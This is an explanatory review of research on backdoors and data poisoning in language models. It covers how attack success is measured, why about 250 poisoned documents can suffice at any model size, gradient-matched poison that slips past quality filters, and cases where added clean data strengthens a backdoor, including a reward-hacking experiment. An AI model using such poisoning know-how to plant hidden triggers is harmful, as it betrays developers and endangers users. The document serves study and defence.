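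Comparing Pass@1 with Pass@32 can show how evenly a backdoor works across prompts. Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter agents, with the file-path trigger, finished training with an average Pass@1 of 10.9% and an average Pass@32 of 51.9%. If every prompt in every model had the same 10.9% chance of setting off the backdoor, Pass@32 would be about 97.5%. Part of the gap comes from differences between the three training runs, whose Pass@1 scores were 1.5%, about 5.5% and 25.7%. If every prompt within a run had the same chance, Pass@32 would still average about 74% across the three runs. The rest of the gap, from 74% to 51.9%, means some prompts set off the backdoor much more readily than others.

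The choice of *k* can also change how alarming a result looks. For the 4-billion-parameter agents, Pass@32 was 92.7% and Pass@1 was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 as their main measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is a good reason to consider repeated attempts, but Pass@32 describes 32 attempts at the same prompt. If the trigger instead turns up in 32 different requests, drawn at random, the chance of at least one success is

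1 − (1 − Pass@1)³².

In the example where half the prompts never work, this comes to 93%, while Pass@32 is 50%. Pass@*k* therefore suits an attacker who can keep retrying one request. Pass@1 is the better starting point for an attack spread over many users, and it measures the risk to one user who encounters the trigger once. Pass@1 is also usually better for comparing models or poison counts, because Pass@32 gets close to 100% while Pass@1 can still rise.

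All four cells need the same *k*, whichever value is chosen. For example, Hu and colleagues found that without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, but on up to 1.0% of prompts when given 32 attempts at each. Comparing a Pass@32 score with the trigger to a per-sample rate without it would exaggerate the trigger's effect.

Once many samples have been drawn, Pass@*k* can be estimated for smaller values of *k* without running the model again. If *c* of *n* samples succeed on a prompt, the estimate is the chance that *k* samples picked at random from the *n* include at least one success. With 2 successes in 32 samples, the estimate for *k* = 8 is about 44%.

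### Small test sets

Suppose that a team tests 100 triggered prompts and 96 succeed. The usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which runs from about 92% to 99.8%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, and these are common in backdoor research. If all 100 prompts succeed, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the team had proved that the backdoor never fails.

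*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and compares several alternatives. One of them, the Wilson score interval, runs from 90% to 98% for 96 successes out of 100, and from 96% to 100% when all 100 succeed.

A similar problem arises when a backdoor never fires without its trigger. If the true rate of false firing is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 1,000 prompts,

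(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.3%.

If a model never misfires in *n* test prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its misfire rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model that never misfired in 1,000 test prompts could therefore still misfire up to about 3,000 times in a million similar requests. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a misfire.

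The rule of three requires independent tests, and repeated samples of one prompt are not independent. Hu and colleagues drew 32 samples for each of 300 ordinary command-line requests, and none of the agents produced the attacker's command after post-training. For any one agent, the upper limit on the share of requests that could set off the backdoor is 1%, because there are only 300 independent tests. Applying the rule to all 9,600 samples would wrongly lower that limit to 0.03%.

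Clustered standard errors deal with the same problem when the rate isn't zero. They treat all the samples from one prompt as a group rather than as independent results. If 100 prompts are sampled 32 times each, and half the prompts always succeed while the other half never do, treating the 3,200 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The correct figure, based on 100 prompts, is 5 points. Real data is less extreme, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that clustered standard errors could be more than three times as large as naive ones on popular benchmarks. It recommends publishing the number of questions, number of clusters and standard error with every score. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free Python library that calculates confidence intervals of this kind from the item-by-item results that testing software already produces.

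### Few training runs

Each of these intervals describes a single trained model and doesn't cover the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which is often the larger source of uncertainty. Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds for Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter agents with the file-path trigger. With 995 test prompts, the sampling error on each score was only about three percentage points. Training a fourth model would have improved the estimate of how well the recipe works, while testing another 10,000 prompts would have added almost nothing.

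For models trained with three seeds, both Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues showed the lowest and highest results as a band around the average. A fourth model trained in the same way would have a 50% chance of falling outside that band, because each of the four models has a one-in-four chance of having the lowest result and the same chance of having the highest. The band is therefore much less likely to contain a new result than a reader would expect if they mistook it for a 95% interval, which is easy to do.

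### A test with p-values

Some researchers instead ask whether a model has learned from certain data at all. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025) planted hidden prompt–response pairs in a dataset so that its owner could later check whether someone had trained a model on it. They could calculate how an unpoisoned model would perform, so the test needs no clean model for comparison.

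Each secret pair consisted of a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one or more random tokens. The researchers wrote poisoned passages meant to change the model's weights much as training on the pair would, while keeping the pair itself out of the training data. Training moves the weights in a direction called the gradient, which depends on the text. The researchers calculated the gradient for the secret pair on a model they had trained themselves, then adjusted 64 passages until their combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction. They scattered copies of these passages through the training data until the copies made up 0.003% of the tokens, and then trained a new model from scratch.

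The team tested the new model by giving it the secret prompt and checking whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, which counted as a hit. They had picked the response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so any model that had never seen the poison had a 20/49,136 chance of a hit on each token, or about 1 in 2,457. For such a model, the number of hits among *N* response tokens follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. The p-value is the probability that an unpoisoned model would get at least as many hits as the tested model did.

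In the main comparison, the team planted four secrets with one-token responses in a model with 360 million parameters and obtained a p-value as low as 10⁻¹⁴. A simpler baseline poison, which placed single tokens from the prompt and the response together in random text, reached 10⁻⁴ at best. Putting the secret pairs directly into the training data worked better than either method, but a developer could disable it by blocking outputs that copy the training data.

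The gap between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁴ looks enormous, but the experiment had only four response tokens. The binomial formula gives these p-values:

| Hits out of four | Hit rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 75% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 100% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A p-value depends on both the strength of the effect and the amount of evidence, so the hit rate is a better measure of how strong the backdoor is. A hit rate of 25% on 20 response tokens would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, nearly as small as the p-value for a perfect score on four tokens. The lowest p-value in the study, 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, came from a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets of five tokens each, and is about what 17 hits out of 20 would give.

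The hit rate counts a token if it is among the 20 most likely, even if its probability of appearing in the output is tiny. A model could therefore have a high hit rate without ever writing the whole response, so the hit rate isn't an attack success rate (ASR) either.

The p-value gives strong evidence that the model learned from the poison, as long as the owner chose the response at random and kept it secret. The calculation holds for every unpoisoned model, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice. But the p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. At 10⁻⁵⁵, a file mix-up or a leaked secret is far more likely than a chance match, so confidence in the result depends on how well the owner has ruled those out. The test also can't show who put the data into the training set, since a developer could have picked up the poisoned passages from someone else's copy.

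The poison still worked when Bouaziz and colleagues changed the conditions. With five-token responses, the share of tokens in the top 20 was 20% for models with 135 million parameters, 80% for those with 360 million and 100% for those with 1.4 billion. Further training on a billion clean tokens didn't change these figures. Poison written with one size of model also worked on others. When a 360-million-parameter model used a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the hit rate was still 59%, but the exact p-value no longer applied because the response was no longer a random draw from that model's vocabulary. The poisoned passages read as nonsense, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality.

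## Does success depend on the number of poisoned examples or on their share?

Pretraining researchers used to fix the share of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allowed their attacker up to 0.1% of the tokens. If an attack needs a fixed share, the attacker must poison more data as the training set grows, and the largest models are the hardest to poison.

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, the number of documents needed would grow quickly, because developers train larger models on more text. A widely used rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens, and whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, would have to plant about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and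 155,000 for the larger one. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would require about six million.

But larger models also learn more from each example, so they might need less poison even though clean text dilutes it. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which effect is stronger, because they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

### The same few documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead of their share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, with the aim of making the model produce gibberish. They used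 three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

At every model size, the backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the number of poisoned tokens that a fixed share of 0.1% would have required.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
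|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The share of poison in the largest model's data was about 22 times lower than in the smallest model's, and the attack worked about as well, so the attacker doesn't need a fixed share. The required number of documents may still vary with model size, because the team tested no amounts between 100 and 250 documents. The results would have looked the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest needed 240.

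The backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in the smaller and larger models. Halfway through training, every model in the 250-document group had processed about 125 poisoned documents, but the largest had processed far more clean text than the smallest. If clean text diluted the poison much, the backdoor would have appeared later in the larger models. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results for the different models overlapped throughout training.

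In the main comparison, the amount of clean text grows with the size of the model, so an equally large gain in learning ability could mask a large dilution effect. The extra runs on half and double the data help to separate the two effects. At the 600-million and 2-billion sizes, the clean text varied fourfold while the model size stayed the same, and 250 documents still worked. Dilution must therefore have a weak effect over that range. The experiment did not include similar runs for the two larger sizes.

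### Rate, density and the number of updates

The team's Pythia runs, which planted the switch from English to German, covered a wider range of poison rates, from 0.1% to 5%. At a low rate, the model trains on much more clean text for each poisoned sequence. Even so, runs at different rates reached similar success rates after the same number of poisoned sequences.

Souly and colleagues tried making 10%, 25% and 50% of the sequences in each poisoned batch poisoned. At higher densities, the model needed to see more poisoned sequences before the backdoor worked. The spacing of the poisoned batches hardly mattered.

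The team hypothesizes that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so extra poison in the same update helps less than poison in a new one. Suppose a backdoor needed exactly five poisoned updates, however much poison each one contained. With batches of 1,024 sequences, a density of 10% would take about 510 poisoned sequences and a density of 50% about 2,560. If only the number of poisoned sequences mattered, both densities would take the same number. The actual results fall between these two cases. At higher density, the model needed more poisoned sequences but slightly fewer poisoned updates. The team left the hypothesis for others to test.

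In a realistic attack, the number of poisoned updates usually equals the number of poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents land at random among the 143,000 batches of a full Pythia run, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch, in which case each document affects a separate update.

The runs started from three Pythia checkpoints, which differed in how much clean text the model had been trained on before any poison. All three reached a high ASR after four fully poisoned batches, although the last checkpoint (step 142,000) had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first (step 35,000). Those four batches contained 4,096 poisoned sequences, many more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The two experiments tested different behaviours, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but needing so many sequences in so few updates fits the hypothesis.

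### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

In fine-tuning, the team varied the amount of clean data much more. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often Llama complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result with the switch to German. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of a set of 1,000, but only 0.05% to 0.09% of a set of 100,000. There is less evidence at the largest size because the cost of training limited the researchers to one run for most settings.

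The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 needed about 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. An attacker usually can't choose the learning rate, so even one who knows the published results can't be sure how many poisoned examples a particular developer's training run would require.

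Clean data also mattered when it all came before the poison. At the start of fine-tuning, 20 poisoned examples planted the backdoor in Llama, but 20 were too few at the end, after thousands of harmless examples. About 100 still worked at that point, and fewer were enough when less harmless training came first. Souly and colleagues suggest that harmless training moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn, though they say they have no good explanation. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such effect, so it may be specific to fine-tuning.

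The team also used a program to search for simple formulas that fit the results, a method called symbolic regression. For Llama, with *P* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, it found

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*P*).

To keep the success rate fixed as the dataset grows, 0.86^*P* × log *n* must stay constant. Squaring *n* doubles log *n*, so 0.86^*P* has to halve, which takes log 2 / log(1/0.86), or about 4.6, extra poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker facing a million examples instead of a thousand would need only about five more poisoned ones. The required number grows roughly as log log *n*, which would be hard to distinguish from no growth. The formula for the Pythia runs doesn't include dataset size.

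These formulas describe the trend better than they predict exact numbers. The GPT-3.5 formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. The researchers also warn that many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, and that the choice among them depends on which mathematical operations the program may use. The formulas are not reliable for datasets far larger than 100,000 examples.

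### A similar threshold with harmless-looking answers

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another fine-tuning backdoor. Their poisoned examples paired harmful requests with a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. They tested 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

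The share of triggered answers that began with the word of agreement rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Neither dataset size nor model size had much effect on this. But the models went on to give harmful content in only 60% to 80% of cases. They had to generalise to that content without ever seeing an example of it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to say the word at about 50 examples, but it stopped there and produced almost no harmful content, even with 400 poisoned examples. If the word of agreement counts as success, the threshold is about 50 for both kinds of model, but if only harmful content counts, the attack on GPT-3.5 never worked. When Tan and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in the training data with harmless ones, the models needed about 150 examples rather than 50 to learn the word reliably. In that version, the trigger raised the smaller Llama model's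 rate of harmful answers only from about 5% to 20%.

This is useful evidence that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but it isn't a fully independent test because the experiment closely follows the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues. Both use the same learning rate, a single pass through the data and a matching number of refusals for each set of poisoned examples. The experiment also varies the amount of data by a factor of 10, compared with 100 in theirs.

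The idea that a small number of poisoned examples is enough predates both papers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 to 400 poisoned examples on models with up to 11 billion parameters. About 100 could make a model treat negative text as positive whenever the text mentioned a chosen name, even in tasks that had no poisoned examples during training. The training data consisted of ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so 100 examples made up roughly 2% of it. Because the experiments didn't vary the amount of clean data, the result is equally consistent with success depending on the number of poisoned examples or on their share. The models also trained on each poisoned example ten times, rather than once as in a single-pass experiment.

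### Preference training

The results from preference training look at first like evidence for the share. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the preference data of 22 models so that a trigger would make them mention a company or a political subject. On three of the models, they varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relation. For Llama-3-8B and a car maker's name, the fitted line was

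log *f* = 143.37 *r* − 7.41,

where *f* is how often the model mentions the name and *r* is the poison rate. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies *f* by about four. The formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 4.5% at a rate of 3% and 79% at a rate of 5%.

This doesn't contradict the findings about count. The dataset stayed the same size, so doubling the rate also doubled the number of poisoned pairs, and the same line would fit if *r* were replaced by that number. To separate the effect of rate from that of count, the researchers would have had to add clean pairs while keeping the poisoned ones fixed.

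The relation also can't hold over the whole range for every target. For a politician's name in the same model, the fitted line reaches 100% at a poisoning rate of about 2.7% and goes above 100% at higher rates, which is impossible. At low rates, the relation predicts very little change. For example, 0.1% of poison would raise mentions of the car maker from 0.06% to 0.07%. The formula therefore doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model's behaviour.

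Their other results show how much the target and trigger matter, even when the number and share of poisoned examples stay the same. At a poison rate of 3%, the trigger raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of the car maker by about 6 percentage points and of the politician by 86. Changing only the trigger moved the increase for the car maker from 5 to 97 points. Triggers that seemed out of place in the text tended to work better than ordinary phrases.

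Preference training may simply be a less efficient way to plant a behaviour. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the preference pairs gave success rates of only 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Both this experiment and *PoisonBench* used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that increases the margin

*m* = log *p*(chosen answer) − log *p*(rejected answer).

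A model can increase the margin between the chosen and rejected answers by making the rejected one less likely, without making the chosen one likely enough to write. Suppose the chosen answer, which is the poisoned one, starts with a probability of one in a billion and the rejected answer with one in a million. If training lowers the rejected answer to one in a trillion, the poisoned answer becomes the more likely of the two, but the model still almost never produces it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers this as a possible reason for the low rates. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the answer in the example, so a threshold of 50 examples for that method is weak evidence of how many preference pairs an attacker would need.

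### Do larger models learn the poison faster?

If clean data dilutes the poison even slightly, something else must offset the dilution when models and datasets grow together. The obvious candidate is larger models' greater ability to learn from few examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by keeping the data and the poison the same across model sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% (at most 100) were poisoned.

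Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, except in Gemma-2, where the larger models seemed more resistant. But two of the three behaviours, answering harmful requests and showing a political bias, had no trigger. The third was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code in a particular year. For the backdoor, Bowen and colleagues call the evidence that larger models learn faster suggestive but inconclusive.

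Other results are more mixed. Wan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as one with 770 million. But in a second experiment, which aimed to make the models give useless answers, their largest model was less susceptible than the smaller ones. In *PoisonBench*, the average effect of the trigger rose from 8 percentage points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter version, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, it was close to zero at both sizes tested.

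Larger models are often easier to poison, but the effect depends on the model family and the behaviour. None of these studies found that size reliably protects a model. Faster learning in larger models may partly explain why the number of poisoned examples needed in pretraining stays nearly constant. It can't explain the fine-tuning results, because there the researchers kept the same model and increased the data a hundredfold.

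### What "near-constant" means

For a given behaviour and training set-up, the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly the same as the clean data grows. That number varies between behaviours and set-ups, so 250 documents won't plant every backdoor in every model. In the experiments here, it ranges from about 20 for a language switch at a high learning rate to 250 for gibberish in pretraining. More complicated behaviours can need far more. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor that made an agent issue hidden tool calls never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Hu and colleagues also never managed to plant their agent backdoor with 250 documents.

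The units differ as well. A pretraining document of 1,680 tokens may contain hundreds of tokens of the target behaviour, while a fine-tuning example may contain one word. Comparing 250 pretraining documents with 50 fine-tuning examples doesn't show that fine-tuning is five times as efficient, because the models saw different amounts of text and learned different things.

One plausible reason the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant is that clean text rarely contains the trigger. Adding more clean text then lowers the share of poison but does little to train the model to behave normally after the trigger. If the trigger were an everyday word that appeared thousands of times in the clean data with normal behaviour, the share of poison among the texts containing that word might matter. Tan and colleagues tried a common word as a trigger and found little difference in attack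 success, but they always put it at the end of the prompt, where it would seldom appear in normal use.

Adding clean data can make a poisoned model look more normal when the trigger is absent, without changing the attacker's success rate. When Tan and colleagues increased the GPT-3.5 dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples and kept the number of poisoned ones fixed, the rate of harmful answers without the trigger fell from about 15% to nearly zero.

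If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, *N*, a filter has to leave fewer than *N* in the data to stop it. When the filter removes a share *r* of the poison, the attacker has to plant *N* / (1 − *r*) documents. For *N* = 250, a filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, which is still a tiny part of a web-scale dataset. A developer who removes poison only until it falls below some small percentage of the data could easily leave enough for the attack to work.

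### Where the share does matter

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and here its share of the data matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* studies this damage. Its experiments compare poisoned and clean models of the same size, with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that contains no poison. The measure is the relative rise in perplexity,

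Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

and the results roughly follow a power law,

Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*,

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. Both change with the size of the model and the length of training. The exponent *a* gives the cost of extra poison: if it is 1, doubling the share doubles the damage, and if it is 2, doubling the share quadruples the damage.

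The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, whereas the simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must be wrong. The theory assumes that a fully trained model is at a minimum of its error, where the error rises with the square of the distance the weights move. It also assumes that a little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, so the error should rise in proportion to ε².

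The proposed explanation for the fractional exponent is that rare examples carry much of the useful information. If a learner limits how much any one example can influence it, a looser limit lets it learn more from rare clean examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence. The best limit therefore depends on the amount of poison, which can produce a fractional exponent. In a language model, the length of training may play a similar role, because longer training lets the model learn rarer patterns but also gives the poison more time to take effect.

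The theory gives exact exponents for a simplified form of linear regression in which each example gives information about only one of many coordinates. The exponent depends on *q*, a number that is lower when extreme examples are more common. It is *q*/(*q* + 2) when there is little clean data for each coordinate and 2 − 2/*q* when there is plenty. For *q* = 2, these come to 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 would cut the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Simulations of this model agreed with both predictions. Applying them to real language models requires further assumptions that remain unproven, especially at very low poison rates.

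These results don't predict whether a trigger will work, because the measure averages over ordinary text and the experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. A backdoor can work perfectly while the average hardly changes. When Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests, no score differed by more than one percentage point.

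The regression model also suggests why the two kinds of result are compatible. When clean data is scarce, a single poisoned example can badly distort the coordinate it affects. The share of poisoned examples then determines how many coordinates are distorted, and therefore the average error, but it has little effect on the error at any one distorted coordinate. Testing a backdoor with its trigger is like measuring the error only at a distorted coordinate.

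## Can adding clean data make the poison stronger?

In the experiments on count and share, extra clean data left the trigger's effect roughly unchanged or weakened it slightly. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found cases where clean data strengthened it. They fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that did almost nothing on their own but produced a working backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

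### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, the trigger. An unmodified copy produced the clean examples by continuing lists for users with other names or no name. A program discarded every answer that wasn't a plain list of 5 to 10 integers, so the training data contained no German words.

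The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, and asked it everyday questions, such as what its favourite colour was. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the student never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, it answered in German on 72% of the prompts with the trigger name. It never answered in German on control prompts, which had another name or none. The 72% is an average over three runs with only 50 triggered answers each, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference from zero is clear.

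Lists of numbers can carry a language preference through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this works only when the teacher and student share the same base model, which suggests that the signal lies in statistical patterns specific to that model.

The added lists made training 21 times as long, and the longer training alone could have explained the result. To check, the team trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the mixture took, and it still never answered in German. They also tried 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, for about as many steps. In those runs, at most 4% of answers were in German, and German answers were about as common with names the student had never seen as with the trigger name.

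Repetition doesn't explain the effect either. The main runs went through the data ten times, but a student reached 84% after a single pass through 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists, which took about the same number of steps.

The team didn't repeat the check on training length for smaller amounts of clean data. A second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the training set at 30,000 lists and changing only the share that is poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned, even though that set had more than three times as many poisoned examples as the 30% set.

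In a separate set of runs with newly generated data, the rate was only 36.7% at 30% poisoned and peaked at 46.0% at 35% poisoned. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the height or position of the peak.

### Is this a quirk of subliminal learning?

A backdoor that depends on hidden patterns in number lists might have little practical importance, and researchers disagree about how robust such patterns are. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer of animal preferences between models rose and then fell as the LoRA adapter got larger, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

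The German backdoor seems less fragile. With Gemma-3-4b-it, another small open model, it appeared at every adapter size the researchers tried and in all nine runs that trained the full set of weights. But six of those nine students later stopped answering in German altogether, so testing only at the end of training would have shown mostly failures.

Three other experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* don't involve subliminal learning. The table shows how often the target behaviour appeared in each, with the main experiment for comparison.

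| Experiment | Poison alone, with trigger | Mixture, with trigger | Mixture, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward-hacking transcripts | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the bird experiment, the poison consisted of 600 requests for the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The clean examples were 20,000 similar requests from users with other names, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. After training on the mixture, the student answered unrelated questions about topics such as banking and immigration as if it were the nineteenth century, but only when the user had the trigger name.

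The 71.9% is probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. In related runs with Gemma, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as nineteenth-century, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Much of the rest contained old-fashioned fragments, which are still a sign of the backdoor because they also appeared only with the trigger name.

The reward-hacking experiment matters most for safety. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for a bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model is less likely to show the behaviour when not asked to. In the reward-hacking experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that gamed a grading rule, and the trigger was a prompt that explicitly asked for such answers. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary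 prompt.

Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, the student gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions with the trigger present, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When 194 were poisoned and 776 were clean, the student's rate was 15.7%. One of its answers to a worried relative was that button batteries are safe to swallow. With a prompt that only resembled the trigger, the rate was 9.5%, against 5.0% for the untrained model, so the backdoor was not very precise.

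This is the smallest of the four effects. The rates are also slightly inflated, because the team reported each run at its worst point in training. Students trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% when measured the same way.

### Creating a backdoor or narrowing one

The digit experiment used a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. They then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and counted how often the classifier labelled them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to 500 poisoned ones raised the rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the other digits instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. All runs had the same number of training steps, so longer training can't be the cause.

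The results on the digits 0 to 4 help explain what happened. When trained on the poison alone, the network classified almost all patched digits in this range as 7s, but it also classified 83.5% of the unpatched ones as 7s. It had mostly learned to label these digits as 7s whether or not they had a patch. Adding clean pictures corrected that, and the patch became the deciding feature.

On these digits, clean data only narrowed a behaviour that the poison had already taught. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, had found the same kind of narrowing in large commercial models. Fine-tuning on insecure code alone makes GPT-4o misbehave on a wide range of topics. When the code was mixed with ordinary chat data, misbehaviour on standard test questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for a code-like answer,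 the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code. Benign examples also keep the backdoor in *SilentCall* tied to its trigger.

Clean data can restrict the bad behaviour to inputs with the trigger, or it can help create the behaviour. The finished model can look the same in both cases, since it misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Researchers can distinguish the two by training a model on the poison alone. If that model misbehaves even without the trigger, the clean data was restricting the behaviour. If it barely misbehaves at all, the clean data was helping to create it.

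### A regression explanation

The proposed explanation is that poisoned data alone doesn't show whether the trait goes with the task (continuing a list of numbers) or with the trigger name, because every poisoned list contains both. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, which makes the name the more likely cause.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, which fits coefficients to the data while penalizing large ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients times a constant that sets its strength. It represents the tendency of fine-tuning to keep the student close to the original model.

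A small case shows how it works. Suppose the task feature has size 3 and the trigger feature has size 1, because the network represents a whole request more strongly than a single name. Let *t* be the coefficient on the task and *g* the coefficient on the trigger. Poisoned examples show the full trait, so with a weak penalty the model needs

3*t* + *g* ≈ 1.

Many pairs of coefficients fit this equation. The sum of squares is 1 if the trigger accounts for the whole trait (*t* = 0, *g* = 1) and about 0.11 if the task does (*t* = 1/3, *g* = 0). The smallest possible sum is 0.10, at *t* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, where the task accounts for nine tenths of the trait and the trigger for one tenth. An everyday question contains the trigger name but no number list, so the student then shows only a tenth of the trait.

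Clean examples add a second requirement, 3*t* ≈ 0, so *t* must now be close to 0 and *g* close to 1. The sum of squares is about ten times as large as before, but no smaller sum fits both kinds of example, and a weak penalty isn't enough to prevent this solution. The trigger now produces nearly all of the trait.

For *P* poisoned and *C* clean examples, the share of the trait that the trigger produces on its own is

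*L* = 1 / (1 + *b*/*P* + *b*/(*a* + *qC*)).

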